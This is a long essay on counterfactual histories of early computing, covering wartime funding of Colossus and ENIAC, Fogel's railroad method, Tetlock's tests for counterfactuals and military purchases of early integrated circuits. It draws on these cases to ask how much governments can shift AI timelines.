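# Counterfactual histories of computing and how far governments can shift AI timelines

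## What it means to say that history could have gone faster or slower

The first electronic computers came out of the Second World War, and governments paid for the best known of them. British codebreakers began using Colossus, a machine for attacking German teleprinter ciphers, in early 1944. The United States Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a calculator for artillery tables, which was finished in late 1945. In the 1960s the American government bought many of the first integrated circuits (chips that combine several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor) for its missiles and Moon programme.

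Historians and economists disagree about what this government spending did. Some think it brought computers and chips forward by years. Others think the technology was coming anyway and the state mainly changed who built it and for what purpose. The disagreement matters today because governments have to guess how far a national AI programme, a ban or export controls would move the date at which AI systems reach a given level of ability, and computing between the 1930s and the 1970s is one of the few places to look for a precedent.

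The simplest version of the dispute is over whether the electronic computer would have come as soon without the Second World War. People who give opposite answers often make compatible claims. Someone who says yes may mean only that electronic computers would have existed by 1960, while someone who says no may mean only that nothing like ENIAC would have run in 1945. Identifying a real disagreement requires more precise terms.

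### The terms

An invented firm makes calculating machines and pays for its research out of sales. The speed of its best model doubles every two years, and if nothing changes, the firm will start selling a machine in 1950 that does 1,000 multiplications a second. In 1943 an army offers it a contract.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some stated cause been absent or different, such as "Without the contract, the thousand-a-second machine would have come in 1950." Such claims are hard to avoid because, as Wilkens (2026) puts it in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, causal reasoning simply is asking how things would have gone had some important factor been different. The baseline is the course that progress would have taken without the state action, here the steady doubling and the 1950 date. Nobody can observe the baseline once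 the army has signed, so it has to come from an argument, and most disagreements about the contract's effect are about the baseline.

Now suppose the firm takes the money and sells its thousand-a-second machine in 1946. This is acceleration, because the same technology arrives earlier than on the baseline. The timeline shift is the number of months or years by which an action moves the date of a given capability. Here it is four years.

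The contract could instead lead the engineers to drop the accounting machine they had planned and build one for shell trajectories. This is redirection, in which effort moves to other designs, uses or places without speeding up overall progress. Or the firm might take the army's money and cancel its own research budget, so that the machine still comes out in 1950 and only the funder changes. This is displacement, which economists call crowding out, in which public money or staff replace private effort that would have happened anyway.

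Real contracts usually mix these cases. If an army pays for ten engineers, perhaps six would have worked on the same machine at the firm's expense, two were moved from another product, and two would otherwise have left the trade. Only the last two are a net addition, so a historian who credits the army with the work of all ten overcounts by a factor of five.

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on events that could easily have gone otherwise. If only one engineer in the country believes that vacuum tubes can replace mechanical switches, and she nearly took a different job in 1942, then the date of the machine is highly contingent. If engineers at six firms have had the same idea, the date is not highly contingent, because losing any one of them would delay the machine only slightly.

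### Paths and end points

Historians of computing have mostly left their counterfactuals implicit. One exception is a mailing-list exchange among some of them, in which Thomas Haigh answered more or less yes to the question in the title of *Does a counterfactual history of the PC still lead us to the same place?* He acknowledged that he risked sounding like a technological determinist, but he saw much less flexibility in where computing ended up than in how it got there.

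One of Haigh's examples is the online world. By the early 1980s the idea of a universal network for email, home shopping and working from home was well established, and over the next decade companies and standards bodies funded many rival attempts to build it. Some such network was coming, but a different attempt could have won. Because the internet and the web won, online publishers had no built-in way to charge tiny sums, and nothing in email proved who had sent it. Those details had large consequences, for newspapers among others.

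The other example is the personal computer. Half a dozen operating systems and several processor families competed in the 1990s, and Haigh can easily imagine Linux or IBM's OS/2 beating Windows. He thinks this would have made little difference by about 2005, because people would still have had reliable modern operating systems on cheap, fast hardware that was shrinking into laptops. He wonders, though, whether this is a failure of his imagination.

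Haigh's argument assumes that hardware keeps improving at roughly the same pace. Graphical interfaces were too slow for ordinary machines in the early 1980s and practical by the end of the decade because chips had become cheaper and faster. In his account, hardware more or less determines when such advances arrive, and companies compete over the rest. If a state had sped up or slowed down hardware progress, the same end points might have come sooner or later. His argument doesn't bear on that possibility.

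A claim about paths and a claim about dates can both be true. Suppose that without the Army's money, the first general-purpose electronic computer comes out of Manchester or IBM in 1950 with quite a different design, and that by 1975 the world's computers look much as they actually did. Then Haigh is right that the end point was hard to avoid, and a historian who credits the Army with bringing the computer forward by five years is also right. A claim that something was inevitable is compatible with a timeline shift of any size unless it includes a date. An action can also change the path without changing the date, which is redirection.

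### The next best alternative

The best-known attempt to measure what would have happened without a particular technology concerns railroads. *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962) summarised the standard account of the 1950s, which held that the railroad was the "sine qua non of American economic growth". Robert Fogel, an economic historian who later won the Nobel prize, thought this confused the importance of a technology with its popularity. He argued that the railroad should be compared with whatever people would have used if it had never existed. In a large, flat country with many rivers, that meant boats, and Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) describes how he worked out which canals Americans would have dug.

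He measured the difference as a social saving, which is the extra cost of moving each ton by the next best means instead of by rail, multiplied by the tons that actually went by rail. Tim Leunig, another economic historian, points out that the gain counts the same whether the railway company collects it in fares or the passengers keep it. The formula overstates the saving in one respect, since people would have shipped less at the higher price.

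Lance Davis's review of Fogel's 1964 book describes the method. For long-distance trade between the Midwest and the East and South, Fogel took four commodities (wheat, corn, beef and pork) that made up 42 percent of farm income, and a sample of 30 out of 825 possible routes. He compared the cheapest way of shipping with and without rail, adding the costs of lost cargoes, slow journeys and frozen canals to water transport. By this estimate, rail saved 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP) in 1890. For shorter trips within regions, he estimated a saving of 1.0 to 1.2 percent, after allowing for the extra canals and better roads that people would have built without rail. He also chose assumptions that went against his own conclusion, for instance that water freight would never have become cheaper. Davis notes as a blemish that Fogel designed a linear programming problem to find the cheapest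 routes but never solved it, and instead used what he assumed the solution would be. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) gives Fogel's upper limit, with everything included, as about 5 percent of GNP.

Economists have since challenged the size of Fogel's estimate, mainly over how well canals could have replaced railroads. Fogel counted as lost only the farmland that would have gone out of use without rail, and thought a small extension of the canals would keep it in use. In a paper also titled *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck instead computed the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and measured how land values rose as the rail network grew between 1870 and 1890. They estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent, and that new canals would have made up only 13 percent of that loss.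 The annual loss is still modest as a share of national output, at a little over 3 percent. Economists who also account for how cheaper freight helped factories grow to an efficient size estimate a far larger loss, about a quarter of American productivity in 1890.

I think Fogel's method has held up better than his estimate. It and the largest of the later estimates differ by a factor of five or more, mostly because the economists make different assumptions about what would have adjusted without railroads.

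The rule can be applied to computers in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to ask what people would have used in 1945 in place of an electronic computer, which was punched-card equipment, calculators built from electrical relays, and rooms full of clerks. This measures how much the machine was worth. The other is to ask who else would have built an electronic computer, and when. Only this second question yields a timeline shift, and the shift can be small even for a very valuable technology. A machine might be enormously better than every alternative while a rival laboratory is six months from completing its own.

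During the Moon race, Fogel (1966) extended his reasoning to spaceflight in *Railroads as an analogy to the space effort*, using the railroads as the test case for claims about what the space programme would do for the economy. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, a statistical study of NASA's spending, count him as an early sceptic of the idea that research aimed at a government mission would produce commercially useful technology. Under his rule, anyone who claims that NASA's early purchase of a product made a difference has to consider what the same engineers and money would have done otherwise, and who else would have bought the product.

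### Judging a might-have-been

Fogel had prices and tonnages. Historians of the first computers mostly have letters, contracts and memories, so they need some other way to tell a good counterfactual from a bad one. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Here they are, applied to the claim that without the war a general-purpose electronic computer would have come in 1950 and not in 1945:

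- Clarity. Say exactly what changes and what follows. "Without the war" could mean no fighting at all, or the same fighting without the Army's contract for ENIAC.
- Logical consistency. The assumptions that link cause to outcome must fit with each other and with the altered cause. Nobody can remove the war and keep the wartime radar laboratories where many engineers learned to handle fast electronic pulses.
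- Historical consistency. Change as few known facts as possible. Cancelling one contract rewrites much less than cancelling the war.
- Theoretical consistency. The links should fit well-established theory, for example that firms underinvest in research whose benefits go mostly to others.
- Statistical consistency. They should also fit known regularities, such as how long comparable inventions took to get from prototype to product.
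- Projectability. The links should imply something that a historian can check elsewhere. If only war money could have produced a computer, then nobody without war money should have been close to building one.

The last test is the most useful because it is the only one that requires the historian to look for new facts. The second and third can conflict because the smallest change to the record often makes no sense on its own.

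Tetlock also found that experts handle these questions poorly when left to themselves. His stock example is the Soviet reforms of the 1980s. In the *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* he recalls that American liberals had feared Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought the system could never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev. Afterwards almost everybody felt vindicated, because each side chose the baseline that suited its theory. Conservatives said that Reagan's pressure had forced the change, and liberals said that a failing economy would have forced it anyway.

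Tetlock also studied this habit under more controlled conditions. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), he found that experts' politics predicted which counterfactuals they accepted, for example whether the Soviet Union would have become milder decades earlier had the Party removed Stalin. He then told experts that researchers had found new documents in the Kremlin archives, and randomly varied whether the documents supported or undermined the expert's view. Experts who got unwelcome evidence found more fault with the research behind it. He also collected forecasts and went back to the forecasters once the outcome was known. Experts who had been at least 80 percent sure were right about 45 percent of the time. Those who had been wrong mostly kept their theories, often arguing that the predicted event had very nearly happened.

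*Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), also by Tetlock, shows the asymmetry most clearly. Experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their explanation of the past, but embraced such claims when they rescued a failed forecast. The effect was strongest among experts who liked simple theories and quick closure.

Encouraging experts to imagine more alternatives can cause a different error, because vivid detail makes a path seem likelier than it was. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to judge, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, how likely a peaceful ending had become and how likely a violent one still was. The two probabilities should have added up to one, but they added up to more, and the excess grew when the researchers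 had the experts break the violent endings down into specific scenarios.

Both errors are easy to make in the history of computing. People who believe in the power of states will tend to conclude that computing would have advanced slowly without the war, while people who trust markets will tend to conclude that it would have advanced quickly. A historian who spells out eight ways the computer could have arrived on time without the Army may become too confident that one of them would have happened. I would put little weight on any estimate of a timeline shift based only on a well-informed person's sense of the period.

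### From a gain to a date

Much of the evidence about technology gives a gain, such as machines becoming four times as fast, rather than a date, and converting between the two takes a little arithmetic.

Suppose some measure of progress multiplies by G every year, and an action gives it a one-off boost by a factor F, after which growth goes on at the old rate. The boosted line then runs ahead of the baseline by the time the baseline needs to grow by F:

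shift in years = log F / log G

The invented firm doubles the speed of its machines every two years, so G is about 1.41. If the army's contract produces a single fourfold jump, the shift is log 4 / log 1.41, or four years. The 1950 machine therefore arrives in 1946, and every later machine also arrives four years early.

The faster the underlying trend, the less time a given boost saves. If computing power quadruples each year, a fourfold jump puts it only one year ahead. On the same trend, a measure that halves the available computing power sets it back six months.

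A lasting change in the growth rate, by contrast, shifts arrival dates by a fixed fraction of the wait. If growth rises from a factor of G to a factor of H a year and stays there, a capability due in T years arrives after T × log G / log H years. If the firm's doubling time falls from 24 months to 18, every wait shrinks by a quarter, so a machine due in two years comes six months early and one due in twenty years comes five years early. If the faster growth lasts only three years before the old rate returns, the firm makes four years' progress in that time and stays one year ahead.

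It therefore matters whether state money gave computing a single push or a lasting change of pace, because someone who assumes the wrong one can be off by a large multiple over a few decades. The lead can also fade. If the army's money only pays for a technique that the firm would have found in 1952 anyway, the lead shrinks to nothing by then.

The formula can also be used to check published estimates of delay. Davis summarises Fogel's result as meaning that, without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year. If income per head grows at, say, 2 percent a year, a loss of 0.6 percent is worth about three and a half months, so Davis's three-month delay is close to the effect of the long-distance saving alone. Adding the 1.2 percent for shorter trips makes the delay about eleven months, and Fogel's ceiling of 5 percent makes it two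 and a half years. All of these delays are small compared with what historians before Fogel believed, but the longest is about eight times the shortest.

### The dates themselves

Any claim that the computer or the chip could have come earlier or later has to start from when things did happen:

- 1937–1941: George Stibitz at Bell Labs and Konrad Zuse in Berlin build calculators from relays, which are electrically operated switches.
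- 1939–1942: John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry at Iowa State College build an electronic machine for solving equations.
- 1944: Colossus starts work in Britain, and Harvard and IBM present the Mark I, an electromechanical calculator.
- 1945–1946: Engineers in Philadelphia finish ENIAC, and the Army shows it to the public.
- 1947: Bell Labs physicists make the first transistor, a solid replacement for the vacuum tube.
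- 1948–1949: Machines at Manchester and then Cambridge run programs held in their own electronic memory.
- 1951: Ferranti in Britain and the makers of UNIVAC in the United States deliver computers to customers.
- 1958–1959: Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor devise the integrated circuit.
- 1962: The designers of the Apollo guidance computer and of the Minuteman II missile choose integrated circuits.
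- 1971: Intel sells the 4004, a microprocessor, which puts the central part of a computer on one chip.

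## Wartime computers in the archives

When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, several groups were already building or planning machines that calculated with electrical switches. A few had begun to replace the switches with vacuum tubes, which have no moving parts and so can turn on and off far faster than a relay. Anyone who thinks the computer was coming anyway has to rest the case on these projects:

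- George Stibitz's relay calculators at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked, and larger versions stayed in service into the 1950s.
- The equation-solver of the physicist John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry, at Iowa State College, could take up to thirty linear equations at once. Its arithmetic worked, but its card reader did not, and it never solved practical problems routinely.
- At National Cash Register (NCR) in Ohio, Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma had a prototype electronic calculator by 1940. They were following the British physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams, who had used gas-filled tubes to count nuclear particles.
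- At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Vannevar Bush conceived a Rapid Arithmetical Machine, and NCR sponsored it. Engineers tested circuits for it but never finished a machine.
- IBM had a small team trying out tubes in place of relays, and by 1941 it had designed an electronic multiplier.
- In Berlin, Konrad Zuse's relay calculators followed a program punched into film, and Helmut Schreyer designed tube circuits.

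The economist Kenneth Flamm describes most of the American projects in *Military Roots*, a chapter of his book *Creating the Computer* (1988). The historian Paul Ceruzzi covers the German work in *Faster, Faster*, a chapter of *Reckoners* (1983). None of these machines was both electronic and programmable. Zuse's were programmable but used slow relays, while Atanasoff's had fast electronic circuits but could only run a fixed sequence of steps. Winegrad and Akera say in *A Short History of the Second American Revolution* (1996) that lack of funds held back both Atanasoff and IBM.

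### What the war paid for

Colossus attacked the Lorenz cipher, which protected messages between German army headquarters. The German machine scrambled each letter with twelve wheels, and a codebreaker had to work out each wheel's starting position. In late 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to do this by counting. To place the first two wheels, someone had to run the message against the wheel patterns at each of the 1,271 possible pairs of starting positions and count the matches. The highest counts pointed to the right pair.

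Nobody could do this routinely by hand. The first machine, Heath Robinson, ran two loops of paper tape side by side, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns, but the tapes were hard to keep synchronized. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, proposed generating the wheel patterns with vacuum tubes, so that only the message tape had to move. The first Colossus had about 1,600 tubes.

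*Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) reconstructs the history of Colossus from files released by the British government. The first machine reached Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, on 18 January 1944 and finished its first job on 5 February. By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each of the earlier Robinson machines. The Post Office built ten Colossi by the end of the war.

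Haigh and Priestley give much of the credit for Colossus to the Post Office of the 1930s. Flowers's group had helped to automate local telephone exchanges, which ran on digital pulses, and was already experimenting with electronic switching before the war. Other engineers there knew how to keep tube amplifiers running on long-distance lines. During the war they had priority and a customer who knew exactly what needed counting. In February 1943 Churchill's chief military adviser authorised whatever staff and materials the work required, although conscription had taken 8,500 of the Post Office's 42,000 engineers. Haigh and Priestley suspect that Flowers's team turned its main effort to Colossus only in about September 1943, which would leave four months for detailed design and construction. The team could work that quickly only because it had already developed many of the parts for the Robinsons.

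The American Army needed firing tables, which told gunners what angle to set for a given range. A person with a desk calculator needed many hours to compute one trajectory, and each table needed hundreds. The best machine available, a mechanical device called a differential analyser, took twenty or thirty minutes per trajectory. The physicist John Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert, at the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia, proposed to do the arithmetic with vacuum tubes, and on 5 June 1943 the Army signed a contract for their machine, ENIAC.

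ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes and did 5,000 additions or 357 multiplications a second, which Ceruzzi puts at about 500 times the speed of any relay computer. He gives the cost as $486,804.22, a figure from the Army's liaison officer, Herman Goldstine, while Flamm says almost $800,000. In February 1946 the press watched ENIAC compute a trajectory in twenty seconds, less time than the shell took to land. The war was over by then, and ENIAC's first real problem, in late 1945, had been a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

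Setting up a new problem on ENIAC meant replugging cables and resetting switches for a day or more. Using punched tape instead would not have worked well, because tape could not feed in instructions nearly as fast as the machine's tubes could carry them out. The ENIAC team therefore planned a successor, EDVAC, which would keep its instructions in the same fast memory as its numbers. Most later computers follow this stored-program design. The mathematician John von Neumann joined the discussions and wrote them up in the spring of 1945 as the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. The draft circulated widely, and Army patent lawyers later ruled that its ideas were in the public domain.

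In the summer of 1946 the Moore School gave a six-week course on the new computers. Flamm says it strongly influenced Maurice Wilkes, whose EDSAC at Cambridge followed the EDVAC design, and got the Navy's codebreakers interested in general-purpose computers. Haigh, Priestley and Rope show in *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”* that ENIAC, after its conversion in April 1948, was the first computer to run programs written in the new EDVAC style.

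Wartime radar work gave early computing skilled engineers and a type of memory. Radar sets send out very short pulses of radio waves, and engineers who had worked on them knew how to build circuits that handled pulses at high speed. Eckert and Wilkes both said this experience had been crucial for them, and much of IBM's post-war electronics group had it too. The memory was the acoustic delay line, which William Shockley of Bell Labs invented during the war to store radar data briefly. Eckert came across it while working on a subcontract from MIT's radar laboratory. EDSAC, EDVAC and UNIVAC all stored their programs in mercury delay lines.

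ENIAC's counting circuits owed less to radar than the delay line did. They came from counters that physicists had built before the war to detect cosmic rays, and from a two-tube switch first published in 1919. A peacetime inventor could have read about both in a library, but not about the delay line.

### Flamm's case and Ridley's

Flamm describes the war as a catalyst that brought together calculating machines, differential analysers, fast electronics and mathematical logic, which had developed separately. He also argues that the military supported computer development through the following decade, when business would not. He estimates that the American government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development by 1950. The figure is rough because he assumed that two large projects made up between a third and a half of the total. About eighty organisations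 built computers in the United States in the 1950s, and in most cases the military or its contractors paid for or bought their first machines.

In a later paper, *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, Flamm put the government's share of computer makers' research spending at perhaps 60 percent in the 1950s and about a third by the mid-1960s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) likewise credits federal money with most of the country's early digital computers.

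The British science writer Matt Ridley disagrees in *How Innovation Works* (2020). In a passage reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, he grants that the counterfactual is hard to discern but says that even without the war, electronic, digital, programmable, general-purpose machines would "undoubtedly" have existed by 1945. He adds that they might have developed faster without secrecy, because separate teams would have shared ideas and used their machines for more than artillery calculations and codebreaking. In keeping with his wider view of invention, he calls ENIAC "not so much invented as evolved" from earlier ideas and machines, a line quoted in The New Atlantis' *Promoting the Useful Arts*.

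Ceruzzi's position lies between the two. He writes that without the need for firing tables, nobody would have built ENIAC, but someone would eventually have built an electronic digital computer, though he doesn't say when.

The date Ridley gives is the weakest part of his case. ENIAC ran its first problem in the last weeks of 1945, after two and a half years of Army funding. For Ridley to be right, a peacetime team would have had to finish at least as early without that funding. He might reply that ENIAC was not the first computer, since Econlib's *Part 7 of a #ReadWithMe series on Matt Ridley’s How Innovation Works* reports that he considers Colossus a better candidate. But Colossus was also built for the war, and Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, call its reputation as a programmable computer a misconception. Ridley's broader complaint, that the war hindered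 work already under way, has more support.

### Projects that stopped and engineers who moved

By the end of 1942 both MIT and NCR had abandoned their civilian electronics research. The MIT researchers went to the nuclear programme. Desch and Mumma started work on a calculator for the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which needed the firing tables, and showed the Army working circuits. Then the Navy's codebreaking office took over their laboratory, despite the Army's protests. Under the Navy, the laboratory grew from 20 people to 1,100 and built about 1,200 codebreaking machines.

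Flamm suspects that the Army paid for ENIAC because it had lost Desch and Mumma. Mauchly had sent his proposal to the Moore School and the Ballistic Research Laboratory in August 1942, and both had ignored it. By the time he resubmitted it the following spring, the Army had lost the two men, and it signed within weeks. Flamm bases this on dates in an unpublished interview with them, and he notes that earlier writers on ENIAC had missed the connection. Winegrad and Akera instead say the Army changed its mind because Allied troops in North Africa were firing over unfamiliar terrain and needed new tables. Both explanations could be true.

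If Flamm is right, NCR might have built the Army an electronic calculator had the Navy left the company's laboratory alone. That machine might even have come before ENIAC, since its builders already had working circuits in 1942. Some of what ENIAC seems to have added would then be work that the war had stopped in Ohio and the Army paid to have redone in Philadelphia.

The war both helped and hindered other computing work too. IBM engineers who had been experimenting with tubes before the war went to Dayton to build codebreaking machines, which interrupted IBM's own effort. One of the IBM men there, Ralph Palmer, came back and set up the electronics group whose 604 calculator went on sale in 1948. Mauchly and Eckert met because the government was paying for a wartime electronics course at the Moore School, and the school hired Mauchly to replace professors who had left for military work. Yet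 Communications of the ACM's *ENIAC Turns 75* describes how backlogs of military orders at companies like General Electric made it hard to get power supplies and other parts for ENIAC.

Money and urgency often produced nothing. Haigh and Priestley list American codebreaking machines that failed or came too late:

- The Army's "Freak" used fast electronic counters and paper tape, much as Colossus did. Engineers began it in mid-1942 and gave it up two years later because neither its counters nor its memory ever worked reliably.
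- The Navy meant its "Amber" to test 335,000 characters a second and got 800. The first of the twenty planned systems arrived after the Allied victory.
- "Madame X", which Bell Labs built out of relays, cost a million dollars and accomplished little, because the British would not share their methods while Bell Labs was designing it.

Haigh and Priestley put the difference down to the Post Office's habit of building equipment that had to run unattended around the clock, and to its close work with the codebreakers. They draw on the historian David Edgerton, who has argued that Britain fought the war with a strong industrial base and plenty of experts. War money bought a working machine quickly where a capable institution already existed. In Britain that was a state telephone service paid for by peacetime budgets, so neither war nor markets fully explains Colossus.

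The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the 1950s. In late 1949 IBM began developing an experimental computer with magnetic tape, the Tape Processing Machine. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, IBM moved engineers from that project to the 701, a scientific computer for defence customers, which it demonstrated in the spring of 1952. The tape machine became IBM's first business computer, the 702, which did not reach customers until 1954. Military demand therefore sped up the 701 and probably delayed the 702. IBM paid for the 701 itself because it expected government sales, so a count of research contracts would miss this effect.

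### What secrecy hid

The British government kept the details of Colossus secret until the mid-1970s. The computer scientist Brian Randell interviewed its builders while the files were still closed and wrote the first detailed account (Randell 1980). The philosopher Jack Copeland suggests that if Britain had made its machines public in 1945, the internet and the personal computer might have come a decade or more earlier.

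Haigh and Priestley think this is fanciful. Flowers's team had built the geometry of the Lorenz wheels into the circuits of Colossus, so the machine was obsolete when Germany surrendered. The mathematician Max Newman, who ran the section that used it, agreed. In June 1945 he proposed keeping two complete machines and saving the counters and tape readers from the others for new computing projects. The Americans turned down a Colossus and asked for a Robinson, which was slower but could compare any two tapes.

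The secrecy did hide the fact that a machine with thousands of tubes could run reliably, which many experts doubted. The public learned this from ENIAC in February 1946, two years after Colossus began work. So British secrecy can't have kept it from outsiders for much more than two years, and few of them were free to act on it during the war. Insiders took the knowledge into post-war work. Newman later led the computer group at Manchester, and Randell found that several post-war British computer projects had their origins in the wartime machines.

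ENIAC's team could publish nothing while building it, but that restriction ended soon after the war. Ceruzzi thinks the lifting of secrecy explains why designers everywhere had settled by 1950 on electronic, digital, binary machines that stored their programs in memory. Von Neumann's group at Princeton sent its drawings to five other laboratories, and engineers in Sweden, Israel, Australia and Moscow made copies without permission. The Navy's codebreaking work stayed secret for much longer, but its main contractor, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), could read reports from the other government projects. In 1950 ERA published a survey of computing methods that became a standard handbook.

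Ridley imagines Zuse, Turing, Mauchly and others meeting at a conference in peacetime. Something similar happened on a small scale. In December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, Atanasoff heard Mauchly speak at a scientific meeting in Philadelphia and told him about the machine he was building. Mauchly went to Iowa the following summer to see it. The visit seems to have encouraged him, and in 1973 a judge voided the ENIAC patent on the ground that Atanasoff had invented the electronic computer first. But the exchange led to no electronic computer until the Army paid for one.

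### Who would have paid

At the time of that visit, Mauchly had no support from his college and would have had to buy every part himself. *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* (2017), an essay on a history-of-technology blog, puts the price of a tube at about $4, and storing one binary digit took two tubes. At that price, ENIAC's 18,000 tubes would have cost $72,000, only about 15 percent of Goldstine's figure for the whole machine. Most of the rest went on other parts and labour.

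Winegrad and Akera say that sponsors would have rejected ENIAC as too expensive at any other time. The peacetime Army was small, with a strength of about 120,000 in 1939 and only a handful of staff in the department responsible for weapons, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *ENIAC World Wide Web*. Even so, it had paid for much of the pre-war work on differential analysers, and the Navy had supported a secret codebreaking machine at MIT. IBM had agreed before the war to build the Harvard Mark I, a relay calculator, as a gift to the university on a budget of $100,000, so peacetime sponsors would evidently spend about that much on a single calculating machine. ENIAC cost almost five times as much, and leading experts advised against it. Stibitz recommended relays, and Bush's colleague Samuel Caldwell thought tubes too unreliable for computing.

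The years just after the war are the nearest thing to a test of what business would have done alone. ENIAC had by then answered the objection about reliability, and still hardly anyone would pay:

- Wartime Navy officers who wanted to start ERA approached seventeen companies, and all of them declined to invest. Their eventual backer had Navy connections, and the Navy bent its own rules to give the firm contracts.
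- NCR refused to go on building machines for the Navy and went back to office equipment.
- IBM's senior engineers advised against making computers for the government's civilian programme, partly for fear of weakening the firm's patents.
- Eckert and Mauchly started their own company in 1946 with the Census Bureau as their main customer. They lost money on a computer for a missile maker, which cost $278,000 to develop against a fixed fee of $100,000, and sold out in 1950.

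This supports Flamm, with one reservation. A firm that expects the government to pay for research has less reason to pay for it itself, so the prospect of government funding may partly explain the reluctance of business. Flamm's footnotes include a case that looks like public money displacing private money. After the war the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, gave MIT money for a computer project, apparently to interest the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who refused military work. Wiener showed little interest, so MIT returned the money and concentrated on Whirlwind, its computer for the Navy.

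Price would also have mattered less with time. In 1950 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency using military money, finished a stored-program computer called SEAC after two years of work. It cost about $188,000, well under half the cost of ENIAC and less than twice IBM's original budget for the Mark I. It had only 750 tubes because its designers used small germanium diodes for the logic. But they also had the EDVAC plan to work from and the mercury memory that came out of radar.

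Without the war, a machine like ENIAC therefore looks very unlikely in 1945. An office-machine company or a government bureau would probably have built an electronic computer by the later 1950s, since IBM was selling electronic calculators in quantity by 1949 and customers wanted more. This is uncertain, though, because the engineers behind those calculators had learned much of their trade during the war, and the most advanced model began as a request from an aircraft company.

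### What the files can settle

Archives can show who wanted a machine, what they paid and what they gave up to get it. They can also overturn a widely repeated story. Flowers recalled in old age that Bletchley Park had not understood his plan and was amazed when Colossus worked. Earlier historians, relying mostly on interviews, portrayed him as a lone engineer defying his superiors. Haigh and Priestley found a note of 1 March 1943 in which Newman called the electronic approach basically right and was glad that the Post Office would pursue it alongside the simpler machine. They think Flowers had confused Newman's project with a real quarrel over the machines for the Enigma cipher, in which managers pushed him out.

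The correction makes Colossus look less dependent on one man. If it existed only because Flowers disobeyed, Britain would not have had the machine had he been posted elsewhere, but if two institutions planned it together, losing him might have meant a worse or later one. The files are patchy even here, though. Haigh and Priestley found no mention of what became Colossus in Bletchley Park's records from April to October 1943, when much of the design must have taken shape.

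Haigh argues more generally in *Does a counterfactual history of the PC still lead us to the same place?* that historical events always have more causes than they needed. A historian who singles out one cause implies that things would have gone differently without it. A contract can prove that the Army paid for ENIAC, but not what machine would have come instead.

NCR is the clearest example. Documents and interviews establish that Desch and Mumma had working circuits in 1942, that the Navy took their laboratory, and that in 1945 the company preferred cash registers to computers. NCR entered the computer business in 1953 by buying a small Californian firm. Nobody knows whether it would have done so ten years earlier if the two engineers had continued their work on circuits.

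## Missiles, the Moon programme and the first integrated circuits

By the late 1950s the United States Air Force was struggling to keep its electronics working. A B-58 bomber carried twelve times as many active electronic components as a wartime B-17, and every connection between components could fail. Complex equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. These figures come from *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command. It attributes the birth and rapid growth of the integrated circuit, which solved the problem, to wise policy at the Defense Department, the Air Force's own management and a willing industry.

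That account treats three government actions as one. The government paid for research into smaller circuits, bought chips once firms could make them, and set requirements for their size and reliability. The research money went mainly to designs that failed. The purchases and requirements mattered much more, and their effect on timing is easier to examine than the Army's effect on ENIAC because the industry kept sales figures.

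### Who paid for the inventions

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments (TI) worked without government funding. He realised that resistors and capacitors, which engineers normally made from other materials, could be made from the same semiconductor as transistors. On 28 August 1958 he showed a working circuit built entirely from semiconductor parts, and by 12 September he had put all the parts on one bar of germanium. The dates are from *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation history of the government's role in microelectronics.

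Kilby's parts still needed fine gold wires, attached by hand. Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian firm, had begun covering transistors with a thin layer of silicon oxide to protect them, a technique called the planar process. His colleague Robert Noyce realised that because the oxide is also an insulator, metal lines laid on top of it could connect the parts without wires. He filed a patent in July 1959. A Fairchild team under Jay Last took until September 1960 to turn the patent into a product, and the first chips went on sale in March 1961 under the name Micrologic (Laws, 2019, *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*). Fairchild paid for the work with its own money.

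Meanwhile the armed services were paying for other ways to shrink a circuit:

- Tinkertoy. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on machines that assembled circuits in tiers around a vacuum tube. The machines worked, but new ways of making transistors had overtaken them by the time the project finished.
- Micro-Module. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mainly at RCA, on a version of Tinkertoy with transistors. It was more reliable than other transistor circuits of the time but still consisted of separate parts and joints.
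- Thin films. An Army laboratory and then the Navy paid for circuits in which resistors and capacitors were films on a glass or ceramic base. The transistors still had to go on separately.
- Molecular electronics. The Air Force wanted a single block of material whose physical properties would do the job of a whole circuit, with no region that corresponded to a particular resistor or transistor. It found a willing contractor in Westinghouse.

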